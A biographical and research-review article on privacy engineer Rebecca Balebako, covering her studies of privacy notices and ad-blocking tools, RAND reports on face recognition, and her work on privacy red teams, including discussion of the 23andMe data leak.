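# Rebecca Balebako: career and work in privacy engineering and AI security

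## From software development to privacy research at Carnegie Mellon, 2001–2014

Rebecca Balebako is a privacy engineer who lives in Switzerland. She wrote software at Harvard University from 2001 to 2004 and at Stanford University from 2004 to 2007, then worked in Togo until 2010 as an information technology specialist for the US Peace Corps. From 2010 to 2014 she studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. She was an information scientist at RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, from January 2014 to May 2018, and taught privacy engineering at Carnegie Mellon as an adjunct professor from 2015 to 2018. She was a privacy engineer at Google from August 2018 to May 2023. She then ran her own consultancy, specialising in privacy red teams, which safely attack an organisation's personal data to see whether a real adversary could reach it. These dates come from *Dr. Rebecca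 Balebako*, her profile page at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), where she is now a lecturer.

Privacy engineering, the technical side of data protection, means designing, building and checking systems so that they handle personal data as promised. In *Generalist Vs Specialist* (2023), Balebako told the podcast host Jamal Ahmed that a privacy engineer might write the code that controls who can open a database. The engineer might also review a new feature and point out that the planned storage period is longer than users would expect, or too short for the company's databases to delete the data in time. Balebako trained in usable privacy, the study of whether people can understand and use the privacy and security features they are given.

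Most of her doctoral work concerns notice and choice, an approach to regulation in which a company discloses what data it collects and how it uses that data, and each person decides whether to accept. The disclosure, called a privacy notice, can be anything from a long policy to a short alert on a screen. *Thesis Defense Slides* (2012), by Patrick Gage Kelley, another doctoral student in the same research group, lists notice first among five principles of fair data handling, ahead of choice, access, security and enforcement. Kelley quoted the usual reason, that a consumer who has had no notice cannot make an informed decision. The approach therefore rests on some factual assumptions about people and software that researchers can test.

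### The route into the field

Balebako earned a bachelor's degree at Mount Holyoke College (1993–1997) and a master's degree at Harvard (2000–2004), most of it while she worked there as a developer. In June 2025, she added a Swiss continuing-education certificate in AI engineering. She said in The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast's *Privacy Red Teams, Protecting People & 23andme's Data Leak* that after about a decade of software engineering, coding alone no longer satisfied her, and she wanted work closer to policy and society's needs.

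Balebako told Ahmed that a problem with a login page led her to privacy. She was working on an information website for farmers. Some of its users were not farmers but worked with them, and visited a cyber cafe perhaps once a week to look things up. She had built a feature for these users and sat behind a few of them to see whether they could use it, but they never got past the login page. They seldom typed, and the page hid the characters of the password, which was one of the first things they had to type. She told her manager that the site had to show the password. The manager refused because anyone in a cyber cafe can read a screen over someone's shoulder. Balebako thought the manager was right too, and had no good answer. She said this happened about a year before she began her doctorate, which by ZHAW's dates was during her Peace Corps posting.

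Balebako's doctorate was in Engineering and Public Policy, a programme that teaches people with a technical background to analyse policy questions. Her adviser was Lorrie Faith Cranor, a professor whose work on usable privacy had drawn Balebako to Carnegie Mellon and who co-wrote all the studies described below. In *Privacy Tool User Studies*, a November 2012 briefing for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, Cranor argued that there were plenty of privacy notices and opt-out tools, and that only user studies could show whether people understood them and could use them effectively.

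### Do the choices work?

Behavioural advertising selects the ads a person sees based on a record of what they have done online. When Balebako began her doctorate, the US advertising industry regulated itself in this area, and its leaders argued that people who disliked the practice already had enough tools to limit it. This claim was hard to check because nobody can tell why an ad appears just by looking at it. Balebako, Pedro G. Leon, Richard Shay, Blase Ur, Yang Wang and Cranor devised a way to check it in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Tools for Limiting Behavioral Advertising* (2012).

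The team ran identical virtual machines (simulated computers) side by side, each with a clean copy of the Firefox browser. On each machine except a control, a script first visited five to ten sites about a single topic, such as weddings, so that advertisers' trackers could register an interest. On every machine, the script then opened a general page, such as the front page of the *New York Times*, saved the text ads on it, and deleted the cookies, the small files advertisers use to recognise a returning browser. It repeated this seven times for every page, because a single visit shows only a few of the ads in rotation.

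To compare two sets of ads, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in each set and treated the counts as two vectors, A and B. They then calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The result is 1 when both sets have the same mix of words and 0 when they share none. The team did the same with the web addresses displayed in the ads. Two control machines running simultaneously scored 0.97, so ordinary rotation accounts for a small difference, and the team cautiously treated scores of 0.90 or higher as no difference. Machines that had visited sites about digital cameras, European travel, bicycling and weddings scored between 0.27 and 0.50 on addresses when compared with the control, which is strong evidence of targeting. A fifth topic, pregnancy, scored 0.90. Google said that it did not use health information for targeting, but the team could not rule out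 that their script had visited too few pages or that no pregnancy ads were running that week.

After establishing targeting for four topics, they repeated the runs with six privacy tools. Two were the opt-out pages of advertising trade groups, where users can ask member companies not to show them targeted ads. The request is stored in cookies on the user's computer. Three tools blocked content: Firefox's own setting against third-party cookies, and the add-ons Ghostery and TACO. The last was Do Not Track, a browser setting that sends sites a request not to track the user. After visits to camera sites, the word "camera" appeared 58 and 60 times in two runs without any tool. It appeared 55 times with Do Not Track on, and never with the opt-out cookies or Firefox's cookie blocking. Ghostery and TACO removed Google's text ads entirely.

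Do Not Track failed because only two of the hundreds of advertising companies had agreed to respect it. About six million Firefox users had turned it on, many of them presumably expecting it to work.

These results cover Google's text ads over three days in November 2011, on topics the team chose because they were likely to attract targeting. The study also measured only ads, not tracking. The trade groups promised only that members would stop showing targeted ads, so companies could still collect the same data about a person who had opted out and no longer saw those ads. The tools also ran under ideal conditions because researchers had configured them. In *Why Johnny Can't Opt Out* (2011), Leon, Ur, Balebako and colleagues watched 45 people install and use nine such tools in a laboratory and found serious usability flaws in every one. Some participants believed they had blocked all behavioural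 advertising when their tool was blocking nothing.

### What people know about their phones

A smartphone app could ask for permission to use data, but the phone gave its owner little idea of what data left the device, how often, or where it went. *Little Brothers Watching You* (2013), which Balebako wrote with Jaeyeon Jung, Wei Lu, Cranor and Carolyn Nguyen, reported a qualitative laboratory study of 19 people. It examined what they believed about two popular games and how they reacted to an interface that displayed the data sharing.

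Balebako, Shay and Cranor recalled in a later paper, *Is Your Inseam a Biometric?* (2014), that the amount of data and where it went surprised participants. Participants also often failed to recognise the names of the advertisers and data aggregators receiving it. With a sample of 19, researchers can show that a misconception exists but can hardly show how common it is. Still, the second finding is a problem for anyone hoping to fix notices by making them more specific, because a complete list of recipients is little help to readers who don't recognise the names. Schaffhauser (2015) reported on a later Carnegie Mellon study with a similar theme in *People are Shocked — Shocked! — When They Learn Just How Much Mobile Data They Share*.

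### The people who have to write the notices

The quality of a privacy notice is limited by what its writer knows. For most apps the writer is a developer, often in a very small company, and researchers had studied users far more than developers. For *The Privacy and Security Behaviors of Smartphone App Developers* (2014), Balebako, Abigail Marsh, Jialiu Lin, Jason Hong and Cranor interviewed 13 developers for about an hour each in August and September 2013, and surveyed 228 more people in the United States who built or managed apps. They left privacy and security out of the recruitment text to avoid attracting only people who cared about them.

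To decide what counted as good behaviour, the team read five sets of guidelines for developers and took the advice common to all: make someone responsible for privacy, publish a clear policy, encrypt data in transit and in storage, and collect only what the app needs. One of the five came from Kamala Harris, then Attorney General of California, whose work on smartphone privacy Balebako later praised to Ahmed as "really good guidelines." None of the developers interviewed knew of any of the five sets. They searched the web, asked friends, or left the matter to lawyers if their company had any. Developers of apps for young children or with health data did, however, know the laws that applied to them.

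Few of the interviewees saw any value in privacy policies. One had never read his own company's. Another thought writing one was a waste of time when he could paste in somebody else's. A third had worked hard to tell users what his app collected and why, as notice and choice calls for, but lost some of them because they saw a warning and assumed something was wrong.

The survey results were more positive. Of the respondents, 83.8% said they encrypted data in transit, 78.1% said their company had a chief privacy officer or equivalent, 57.9% said they had a privacy policy on their website and 57.0% said they encrypted everything they collected. Company size had a strong effect. No one working alone reported having a privacy officer, compared with 58.8% in companies of two to nine people and 92.6% in those of 31 to 100. The share dropped again in larger companies, perhaps because developers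 there know less about what colleagues do. Size also made a significant difference to having a policy and to encrypting everything, but not to encrypting data in transit, where the result (p = .009) missed the stricter threshold of .006 used to account for running eight tests. How a company earned its money made no significant difference to any of the four behaviours.

How developers earned money was associated with how much data their apps collected. Of the ten sensitive kinds of data listed in the survey, developers who relied on advertising alone collected 6.48 on average, compared with 3.78 for those who only sold paid downloads. Nearly three quarters of all respondents collected a list of the other apps on the phone, which can reveal a person's health or family situation.

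About 42% of the developers said their app used no third-party tools, such as ready-made components for ads and usage statistics. Yet in other answers, 70% of that group named an advertising company whose services they used, and 87% named an analytics company. Some may have misread the question, but developers who do not think of these components as third-party tools will not mention them in a privacy notice, even if they are honest.

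All of this is self-reported, and the authors presented it that way. Almost half the survey respondents worked in companies of 31 to 100 people, the group that reported the best behaviour, while most interviewees came from firms with fewer than ten. That probably explains why formal training was rare in the interviews but nearly universal in the survey, where only 7.3% had none. The survey's overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to app developers in general, and the differences between large and small companies are more reliable.

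### Testing the wording of a national notice

In June 2012 the NTIA brought together app companies, consumer groups and privacy lawyers to agree on a short, standard privacy notice for apps. Balebako took part. After a year of meetings, the draft code listed seven types of data and eight types of recipient that an app would have to disclose, each with a brief definition in brackets. Nobody had tested the wording on the public. Balebako belonged to a usability subgroup that met several times without agreeing on what to test or who should pay, and some members did not want user tests of wording that had been so hard to agree on. She and colleagues then ran their own test with Carnegie Mellon money. The slides of her talk on the study, *A Case Study on the Role of Usability Studies in Developing Public Policy*, give the cost as $913.35, excluding the students' time.

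In May 2013 they recruited 791 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them a dollar each. Participants read ten short descriptions of apps and sorted the data and the recipients into the draft's categories, making 52 decisions each. Of the participants, 416 saw only the category names and 375 also saw the definitions. Four people who had helped negotiate the code took the same survey.

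The negotiators had agreed on the terms but not on what they meant, so the researchers could not mark answers right or wrong. Instead, they counted an item as commonly understood if more than 60% of participants put it in the same category. Of the 52 items, 23 did not meet that threshold.

The inseam in the title refers to a measurement requested by HipClothes, a fictional app that suggests clothes based on a user's measurements. The draft defined biometrics as "information about your body", which seems to cover an inseam measurement, but its examples were data such as fingerprints and voice prints. Of the participants who saw only the category names, 45.9% classified inseam as biometrics. The share was 69.1% among those who also saw the definition. Only two of the four experts chose biometrics. All four experts classified sleep data from a fitness app as health information, while more participants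 chose biometrics than any other category.

Reading the definitions sometimes reduced agreement. For a user's video history, it fell from 70% to 51.5%, probably because the word "video" appeared in the definition of a different category, user files. Participants had more trouble categorising recipients than data. They used "consumer data resellers" for six different kinds of company, apparently applying it to anything they did not recognise, while the experts used it for one. User names, phone identifiers and social security numbers also fitted no category, so an app could share them without disclosing it in the notice, and participants seemed to assume that the categories covered everything.

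Cranor said of the draft terms that "even the experts weren't sure how to apply them," a comment the IAPP reported to privacy professionals in *Study says short form notice can be ambiguous*. The expert sample was small, four out of a group of 25 to 50, and the authors made no statistical claims about it. Participants sorted data into categories, as a developer does when writing a notice, whereas a user sees the category and has to guess the data. The authors thought the user's task was harder, so they expected real understanding to be lower than their figures. They tested no alternative wordings, so they could say that the terms were unclear but not which terms would be better.

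They published the results as a technical report on July 17, 2013, eight days before the final meeting. The negotiators discussed it and approved the code anyway. In the paper, Balebako and her colleagues blamed the lack of a budget, fatigue after a year of talks, and a disagreement that no test could have settled. Some representatives of app developers thought a notice had failed if it put people off downloading an app, while some consumer advocates thought that was its purpose. Balebako and her colleagues advised other academics to test early, without waiting for the stakeholders to agree on a design, and to attach a one-page summary. They admitted that academic incentives discourage this. Conference reviewers had first rejected the paper as too small a contribution, and it appeared only after Balebako and her colleagues had recast it as a case study in policymaking.

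### The thesis and the limits of notice

Balebako's thesis, *Mitigating the Risks of Smartphone Data Sharing*, contains five studies, two of them on the ecosystem through which phone data travels. Earlier researchers had studied particular security flaws or what users expected; she wanted to examine the risks across the whole system and what might reduce them. She told Ahmed she was asking whether people were getting the right notices, whether governments should regulate notices, and whether the notices revealed what was really going on behind the scenes. She then published a long article with Cristian Bravo-Lillo and Cranor in a law and policy journal in 2015, adding the question *Is Notice Enough* to the start of the thesis title.

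The 2014 papers suggest that clearer notices would not be enough, because much of the trouble lies outside the notice. Clearer categories would help readers, but they would not tell a developer what an advertising component collects. The company behind that component has little or no relationship with the phone's owner, so it has little reason to explain what it collects. Balebako and colleagues suggested that legislation might be needed to make such companies disclose their practices to developers and users. They also favoured a standard notice that every app would have to show, so that developers who were open about their practices would no longer lose users to those who were not. *Improving App Privacy* (Balebako and Cranor, 2014), a follow-up to the developer study, proposed nudges for developers and a public policy that gives every party in app development a reason to protect privacy.

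In 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, recommended that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, concentrate on substantive privacy protections rather than notice. EPIC's *Study Finds Flaws in Proposed Mobile Short-Form Notice* (2013) took the inseam results as support for that recommendation. Balebako and her co-authors instead wanted notices tested before they became policy, and she later helped to write a framework for designing them.

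## Privacy policy work at RAND, 2014–2018

For most of her time at RAND, Balebako also taught privacy engineering at Carnegie Mellon. Her ZHAW page lists her RAND start date as January 2014, but a trade news story, Biometric Update's *Protecting privacy, preventing bias in facial recognition essential, RAND study says* (2020), gives 2015. She told Ahmed that one of her main reasons for taking the job was that she needed to stay in Pittsburgh. The question she heard most often, including from people she later mentored at Google, was whether to work in government, academia or industry. She thought policy work got less credit than it deserved, partly because big technology companies pay people to promote them as employers.

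Balebako told Ahmed that people who work on policy have to find principles that will work for the most people. They go "a level up" from details such as how one camera at a border crossing uses face recognition or stores its data, which an engineer reviewing that camera would need. She enjoyed working at the higher level because a good principle can affect many people. But a general principle can fit a particular system badly, a problem that appears in her own work on face recognition.

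### A framework for designing notices

Balebako continued her research on privacy notices after her doctorate. The earlier studies had found faults in particular notices, but developers had little guidance on writing better ones. In *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (2015), Schaub, Balebako and colleagues surveyed the existing research and sorted designers' options into a common set of terms. Watches and smart home devices made the need for guidance more pressing, because a long policy is even harder to read on a tiny screen and some devices have no screen.

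The framework has four dimensions, which Schaub (2019) later set out on a slide:

- **Timing** is when the notice appears: at setup, just before the system collects something, when the context calls for it, at regular intervals, continuously, or when the user asks.
- **Channel** is where it appears: on the device in use (primary), somewhere else such as email (secondary), or in a public place.
- **Modality** is its form: something to see, hear or feel, or data that another machine can read and turn into a notice.
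- **Control** is how the notice relates to a choice. A blocking notice holds the user up until they choose. A non-blocking one offers the choice without holding them up, and a decoupled one leaves the choice to a separate place, such as a settings page.

HipClothes, the fictional clothing app from the inseam study, could combine several of these. At setup, a short screen could explain that the app stores body measurements. When the user first taps the inseam field, a just-in-time notice could name the shops that would receive the measurement and block the app until the user agrees or refuses. A monthly email listing what the app had shared, with a link to the settings page, would be a periodic, secondary and decoupled notice. If a partner shop used a camera to measure its customers, passers-by in view of the camera would never see the app. They would need a public notice, such as a sign about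 video surveillance, an example given by UFSC, a Brazilian university.

None of this replaces the full privacy policy, which Schaub described in Campus Technology's *Research* (2016) as "a starting point" rather than an effective notice. He and his colleagues wanted designers to plan notices along with the rest of the system instead of adding them at the end. In a follow-up, *Designing Effective Privacy Notices and Controls* (2017), Schaub, Balebako and Cranor examined why existing notices leave people uninformed and helpless, and argued for notices that are relevant, understandable and actionable.

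The framework is useful mainly as a list of alternatives to another pop-up. The makers of HipClothes would still have to test which alternative their users understand. The framework also doesn't help developers who don't know what an advertising component collects, a problem Balebako had found in her doctoral work. Researchers at a 2025 seminar, *Grand Challenges for Research on Privacy Documents*, concluded that privacy policies and similar texts still mainly serve companies' need to comply with the law.

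### Nudges, and what people think privacy is

Even when a notice is clear, the person deciding may be thinking about something else. In *The nudge puzzle*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2021) gave the example of a shopper who wants to check email and has to pick a WiFi network. Security may not be the shopper's main concern, and a nudge can draw attention to it. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs.

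*Nudges for Privacy and Security* (Acquisti, Adjerid and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on nudges from several disciplines. Balebako was one of its twelve authors. The description of a National Science Foundation grant that supported the work, reproduced on the database Grantome, attributes bad privacy decisions partly to missing information and limited ability to process it, and partly to poor self-control and limited self-knowledge. A notice can supply the missing information but does little about self-control, which is a reason to study nudges as well.

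Acquisti and colleagues also discussed the shortcomings and ethical problems of nudging. For example, the designer has to decide which choice is better for the user, and a designer with other interests can use the same techniques to get more data. Feng, Yao and Sadeh (2021), in *Designing Meaningful Privacy Choice Experiences for Users*, listed hidden options and preselected choices among the manipulative designs already in use. They proposed a design space for privacy choices to complement the earlier one for notices.

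Balebako's last study from these years, *Turtles, Locks, and Bathrooms* (Oates, Ahmadullah and colleagues, 2018), analysed 366 drawings that answered the question "What does privacy mean to you?" The paper lists Balebako's affiliation as Carnegie Mellon. A project that began in an art residency at the university collected the drawings between November 2014 and January 2018 from school and college classes, Mechanical Turk, community events in Pittsburgh and privacy events around Washington. Contributors were aged 4 to 91. About 34% of the drawings came from classes or events for privacy and security students or professionals, and the team treated these as the work of experts.

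The researchers drew up 102 codes for what a drawing might contain, such as a lock, a bathroom or surveillance. Two of them coded the same 73 drawings until their score on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, passed 0.8. Researchers usually accept 0.6. The two then divided the remaining drawings between them.

Locks appeared in 20% of the drawings. Non-experts more often drew physical spaces such as bathrooms, while experts more often drew data, sometimes with filters that let some of it through. Of 75 drawings by young children, only two showed anything digital or on social media. Of the 19 drawings with families, 12 were about relatives intruding.

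Oates and colleagues were most concerned that so many people drew privacy as a wall or a door, with access either open to everyone or closed to everyone. People who think of privacy this way see the danger in sharing anything at all, and may overlook what happens to data they do share, for example when a company combines many harmless details into a revealing profile. The researchers suggested teaching people some of the experts' images instead. They also liked a simpler image, the turtle's shell, which the animal carries and controls, and which is both its protection and its home.

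None of the drawings in the study contained anything like the AdChoices icon, the advertising industry's symbol for targeted ads. The study also suggests that privacy icons need accompanying text. For 19 of the 73 drawings, at least one coder could not tell what the picture had to do with privacy without the written description. With the descriptions, the number fell to four.

The percentages are a weaker guide to what the public thinks. The drawings were not collected to a fixed protocol, educated people were probably overrepresented, and people may draw whatever is easiest. No drawing showed blackmail, perhaps because nobody thought of it or because nobody knew how to draw it. The news probably influenced the drawings too, since 12 referred to the US National Security Agency, whose surveillance Edward Snowden had recently exposed.

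### Consumer data and three imagined futures

At RAND, Balebako and John S. Davis also gave a briefing for Congress on consumer data, and RAND released the briefing as a podcast. They covered the benefits and risks of data sharing, ways for individuals and industry to protect privacy, the differences between US and European law, and the options open to Congress.

She then wrote a chapter on privacy technologies with William Welser IV, Cameron Colquhoun and Osonde Osoba for Davis and Nacht's *Strategic Latency* (2018), a book on technology and national security from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Strategic latency is the potential of an immature technology to change the balance of power between countries once it matures. The four authors applied the idea to personal data and wrote that US companies held most of it. They held structured brainstorming sessions with almost two dozen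 researchers and experts from fields including computer science, history and psychology, and imagined three versions of the United States in 2040. Each version follows from earlier decisions about nine privacy instruments, and the authors considered how it would affect the country's military and intelligence services, economy, government and appeal abroad.

In the first future, Americans put health and happiness ahead of economic growth. Misusing health data is a felony, nobody may sell a person's images or information without explicit permission, and children's pictures online have expiry dates. People therefore share sensitive data willingly, which benefits medicine. But US intelligence agencies lose access to data on citizens' behaviour.

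In the second, growth and convenience come first. Four technology companies account for half of the world's GDP and give away transport and artificial organs in return for data. The rich can pay to opt out of intrusive services or have damaging information forgotten, while anyone with a criminal record can never delete it. The companies guard their data well, so data security is strong, but people have almost no privacy. The country's government and military are weaker.

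In the third future, a series of terrorist attacks begins in 2021. The government gains broad access to all the data companies hold, and it expects each citizen to produce a normal amount, because too little suggests concealment and too much suggests conspiracy. It still struggles to control online groups whose encryption improves faster than the government can learn to break it.

Balebako and her co-authors assigned no probabilities to these futures, which they meant to help people think about which ones to want and which to avoid. The futures are weak evidence for any particular policy because each combines privacy decisions with many other factors. The attacks in the third future, for instance, would change the country regardless of its privacy laws. In the first future, people are willing to share their data mostly because of law, enforcement and better security, which shows how far Balebako's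 work had moved beyond notices.

### Face recognition

Balebako has said that she advised the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on face recognition while at RAND. *Face Recognition Technologies* (Yeung et al., 2020), which she wrote with Yeung, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria and Michael Chaykowsky, was meant to help the department buy and oversee such systems. It was published on May 14, 2020, two years after she left RAND. DHS did not commission the report, but Biometric Update reported that the department funded it indirectly, through the RAND division that runs a research centre for DHS.

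Yeung and colleagues defined privacy as a person's ability to control information about them, and undesirable bias as the inaccurate representation of a group because of demographic or other characteristics. They judged a proposed system by whether the person consents and whether the system verifies an identity, by comparing one image with one stored image, or finds out who someone is, by comparing one or more images with many.

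Passport checks at a border, which involve consent and a one-to-one comparison, have the highest accuracy and the lowest privacy risk. Picking a face out of an airport crowd, without consent and against many images, has the lowest accuracy and the highest privacy risk. The other two examples have medium accuracy. Visa screening has low privacy risk and presumably involves the applicant's consent and a search of many images. Detainee identification has high privacy risk and presumably involves a one-to-one comparison without consent.

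These placings seem to conflict with the report's first key finding, that every system requires a trade-off between accuracy and privacy, because the most accurate of the four examples carries the least privacy risk. Cooperation probably helps with both. A traveller who faces the camera in good light gives the software a better image, and a one-to-one check needs only one stored picture. A trade-off can still arise within a single system, for example if its operator keeps more photographs to check doubtful matches. The finding makes sense as a warning about such choices, but not as a rule for comparing different kinds of system.

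Face recognition can also be accurate without consent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), US citizens entering the country can choose whether to use face recognition, and the government deletes their photos after 12 hours. Non-citizens have to take part, and the government keeps their photos for 75 years. The same camera can be used for both groups, so the lack of consent need not reduce accuracy, but the privacy risk is very different. This is the kind of detail about a single border camera that Balebako said policy work leaves out.

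Yeung and colleagues also used case studies to identify five red flags:

- a complex system that puts personal information to unexpected or secondary uses
- capturing images without the person's consent
- no accessible way to get a wrong match put right
- poor training data, which can perpetuate human bias
- human interpretation of the results, which can add bias and require the operator to store more full-face images or video

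They recommended that agencies protect the data they gather in public places, reduce it through anonymisation or other means, and strictly limit who can access it. They also advised agencies to examine the size and make-up of their image sets, keep bias out of their watch lists, and set matching thresholds that produce an acceptable number of false positives, in which the software matches two different people. They called the project exploratory, based the two questions on a literature review, and left reviews of existing systems' accuracy to future work.

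More recent evidence supports their ranking of easy and hard cases. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best system as of January 2025 missed about one correct match in 800 when comparing two good frontal photos, at a threshold that allowed one false match in about 33,000. Performance drops quickly as images get worse. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a leading system missed about one match in 500 with mugshots, but one in 30 when comparing kiosk photos with visa pictures; surveillance footage is even harder.

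Better accuracy has not removed the bias. Among the ten best systems in NIST's tests, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because cameras and labelling differ between countries. The chief scientist of one leading company put the difference between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) found very low error rates under ideal conditions but a higher risk of false identification for some groups.

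By March 2026, false matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. The Federation of American Scientists argued that having an officer check the match is not enough to prevent such arrests, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on faces that people also find hard to match.

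## Privacy testing at Google and in independent consulting, from 2018

Balebako worked at Google from August 2018 to May 2023. She was a manager on the Google Privacy Red Team, according to the notes to her interview with Ahmed. Google had begun planning such a team in 2012, according to IT World Canada's *Meta makes the case for creating a privacy red team*. Infopackets' *Google's Elite 'Privacy Red Team' Protects Users* quoted the company's advertisement for an engineer to find and help resolve privacy risks in all its existing products, services and business processes.

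By October 2023 Balebako was running her own firm, Balebako Privacy Engineer, from Switzerland. About once a quarter she taught two live 90-minute courses on testing privacy against motivated attackers. One covered the fundamentals, including whether a company needs such a test, and the other covered case studies. She warned Ahmed that 90 minutes would not make anyone an expert. She also gave away an e-book on the subject. That month she appeared in Privado's webinar *Introduction to Privacy Red Teaming* with Sam Suri, a researcher in "offensive privacy" at Apple.

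She told Ahmed that privacy testing was roughly where software testing had been 20 years earlier. At her job then, nobody wrote unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works as intended. She tried them and found they saved hours of debugging and made her decide in advance what the code should do. She expects privacy tests to do the same, because a company can't write one until it has decided what it is most worried about. The test then records that decision in a form engineers already understand.

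### An adversary, personal data and a test

In an October 2023 interview on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, Balebako told the host, Debra Farber, that an adversarial privacy test has three elements. It involves an adversary who is motivated to get the data. It targets personal data rather than the company's finances or trade secrets. Finally, it is a test, so the people who run it must not harm anyone whose data they are trying to reach. Some companies start with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Others have never thought about who their privacy adversaries are and write the threat model as part of the test.

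A privacy red team runs one type of adversarial privacy test, with a set scope, a chosen adversary and a specific goal. Balebako gave the example of finding the mayor of Boston in a data set. If the names have been removed, this is re-identification, which means working out who a person is from the remaining data. The red team does whatever its scope allows to reach the goal. The company's incident response staff, the blue team, should notice the attack and respond, so the exercise also tests part of the company's plan for a data breach. The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from military exercises in which some soldiers play the enemy.

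Balebako divides a red team's work into preparing, attacking and communicating. The attack gets the most attention but takes the least work. In preparation, the team chooses the adversary, sets limits on what it may do and decides how to avoid harming real users, for example by building a separate database of invented ones. During the attack, the team might pose as an employee and re-identify people in an internal database. Team members usually meet every day to report what worked and plan the next day. Afterwards they have to describe each step in enough detail for engineers to follow and explain to the company's leaders why the result matters, because the findings have little effect unless somebody is persuaded to act on them.

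### Other ways to look for the same problems

Security red teams also play an attacker with a goal, and Balebako said they overlap a good deal with privacy red teams. But a privacy team will ask what a hostile person could learn from a feature that works as intended, which a security team may ignore. The skills also differ. Security experts have so many flaws and patches to follow that it is hard for them to keep privacy in mind too, and Balebako said she could not recognise the latest Windows vulnerabilities herself.

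She compared a vulnerability analysis to trying every door in a building and listing those that open. A red team goes through the first door that opens and continues towards its goal, perhaps leaving other doors untried. The analyst's list is therefore more complete, but the red team can show how several weaknesses combine to cause harm.

Balebako thinks bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they find, can be unexpectedly expensive when used for privacy. Although the company pays only for results, its staff have to assess every report. Her hypothetical example is a photo-sharing app that promises to delete pictures after seven days. A user complains that one is still there. The company replies that the user saved it as a favourite, which it took as a request to keep it, and the user answers that this was never clear. They can argue for a long time about whether the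 feature or the explanation is at fault.

Security specialists share a system for scoring the severity of flaws. They argue about it, but it helps them decide quickly. Balebako said privacy has no equivalent, so a company may put a lot of effort into a report while holding a written record of a risk it has not dealt with. That can be uncomfortable in privacy departments that grew out of legal ones, where people may prefer not to document a problem.

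A severity score would not fully resolve the photo dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether there is a flaw to score. In Schwartz (2022), *Meta Takes Offensive Posture With Privacy Red Team*, Scott Tenaglia, who managed Meta's privacy red team, said privacy findings are subjective because laws differ from place to place, companies make different promises, and users may feel wronged even when a company has obeyed the law and kept its promises. A score could help a company rank the flaws it acknowledges, but someone would still have to decide whose expectations count.

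### Who should run a red team exercise

Balebako does not recommend privacy red teams to everyone. If a company still handles privacy case by case, she said, a red team exercise is "too easy and too expensive". The attackers will get in without learning much, and there may be no blue team to test. She would have the company organize its privacy work before testing it.

Farber pointed out that Meta, TikTok, Apple and Google all had or were building privacy red teams, and that big technology companies were also some of the most notorious privacy violators. She asked whether this meant the teams did not work. Balebako thought the companies had probably been fined before they set up the teams. Regulators had made many of them improve their privacy programmes, and only then was a red team worth having. That is plausible, but it also means we can learn little about how well the teams work from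 which companies have them.

Few organisations may meet Balebako's condition of having a mature privacy programme. Cat Coode, a Canadian privacy consultant, told IT World Canada in 2022 that well-known retailers, banks and hospitals lacked the staff even for routine privacy impact assessments. For a smaller company with a mature programme, Balebako suggested training some of its security staff in privacy, or hiring outside testers once or twice a year. She expected outside contracts to grow before in-house teams did, though she was selling such services herself.

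David Renardy, an engineer on Meta's team, was more doubtful about using outsiders. In his conference talk *Utilizing Your Red Team For Privacy* (Renardy, 2023), he said that purely external privacy exercises can be difficult. People who know the product help carry out the attack and fix the problems it exposes, and internal tools make the attack easier to demonstrate. A company that hires outsiders could reduce the difficulty by assigning one of its own engineers to work with them.

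Balebako mainly advised managers setting up a team to get leadership to commit to fixing what the team finds. She also recommended hiring someone with experience in usable privacy, her own field at Carnegie Mellon, because an exercise may depend on whether users understand a notice or a setting.

### The 23andMe leak

In October 2023, lists of customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe appeared on the dark web. Farber, who is Ashkenazi, said that one list contained a million Ashkenazi Jews and that another, she believed, contained Chinese users. 23andMe had told her that her information was exposed, although the attackers had got in through the accounts of people she was connected to, not her own.

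Farber and Balebako described the attack as having two parts. The attackers first used credential stuffing, which means trying usernames and passwords stolen from other sites, and works on anyone who has reused a password. Once inside an account, they used a feature that helps customers find people with similar DNA to see information about the customer's relatives on the site. The feature was working as intended, but one person's reused password could expose many others whose own passwords were strong.

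Balebako criticized the login as too weak for such sensitive data. Customers needed only a username and password, and Farber noted that a second login step was optional. According to Farber, 23andMe said it had not suffered a breach and told customers to use stronger passwords. Balebako said that when a company reports no security breach but the news looks like a privacy leak, a privacy red team would probably have found the problem.

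She was speaking with hindsight, and neither she nor Farber mentioned what tests 23andMe had run. Credential stuffing is also a familiar attack that a security team should be able to find. Her method would have added more in the second part. To prepare, a privacy red team could have chosen an adversary who has stolen passwords and wants a list of people from one ethnic group, and set up accounts for fictional customers with fictional relatives. It could then have logged in to a few of these accounts, counted how many relatives each one revealed, and checked whether the blue team noticed. The leaders would have learned roughly how many people one reused password could expose, which a test of whether the matching feature worked would not have shown.

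Meta's team measures something similar. In The Register's *Meta privacy red team lead* (2022), Tenaglia gave the example of scraping, the automated collection of large amounts of data from a website. His team would see how much data it could collect before reaching the site's limit on requests, then look for a way around the limit.

Balebako concluded from the leak that any organisation whose database could identify people at higher risk of violence, such as Jewish people or members of Black churches in the United States, has to think about who would want a list of those people and how to protect them.

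### When the adversary is a mistake

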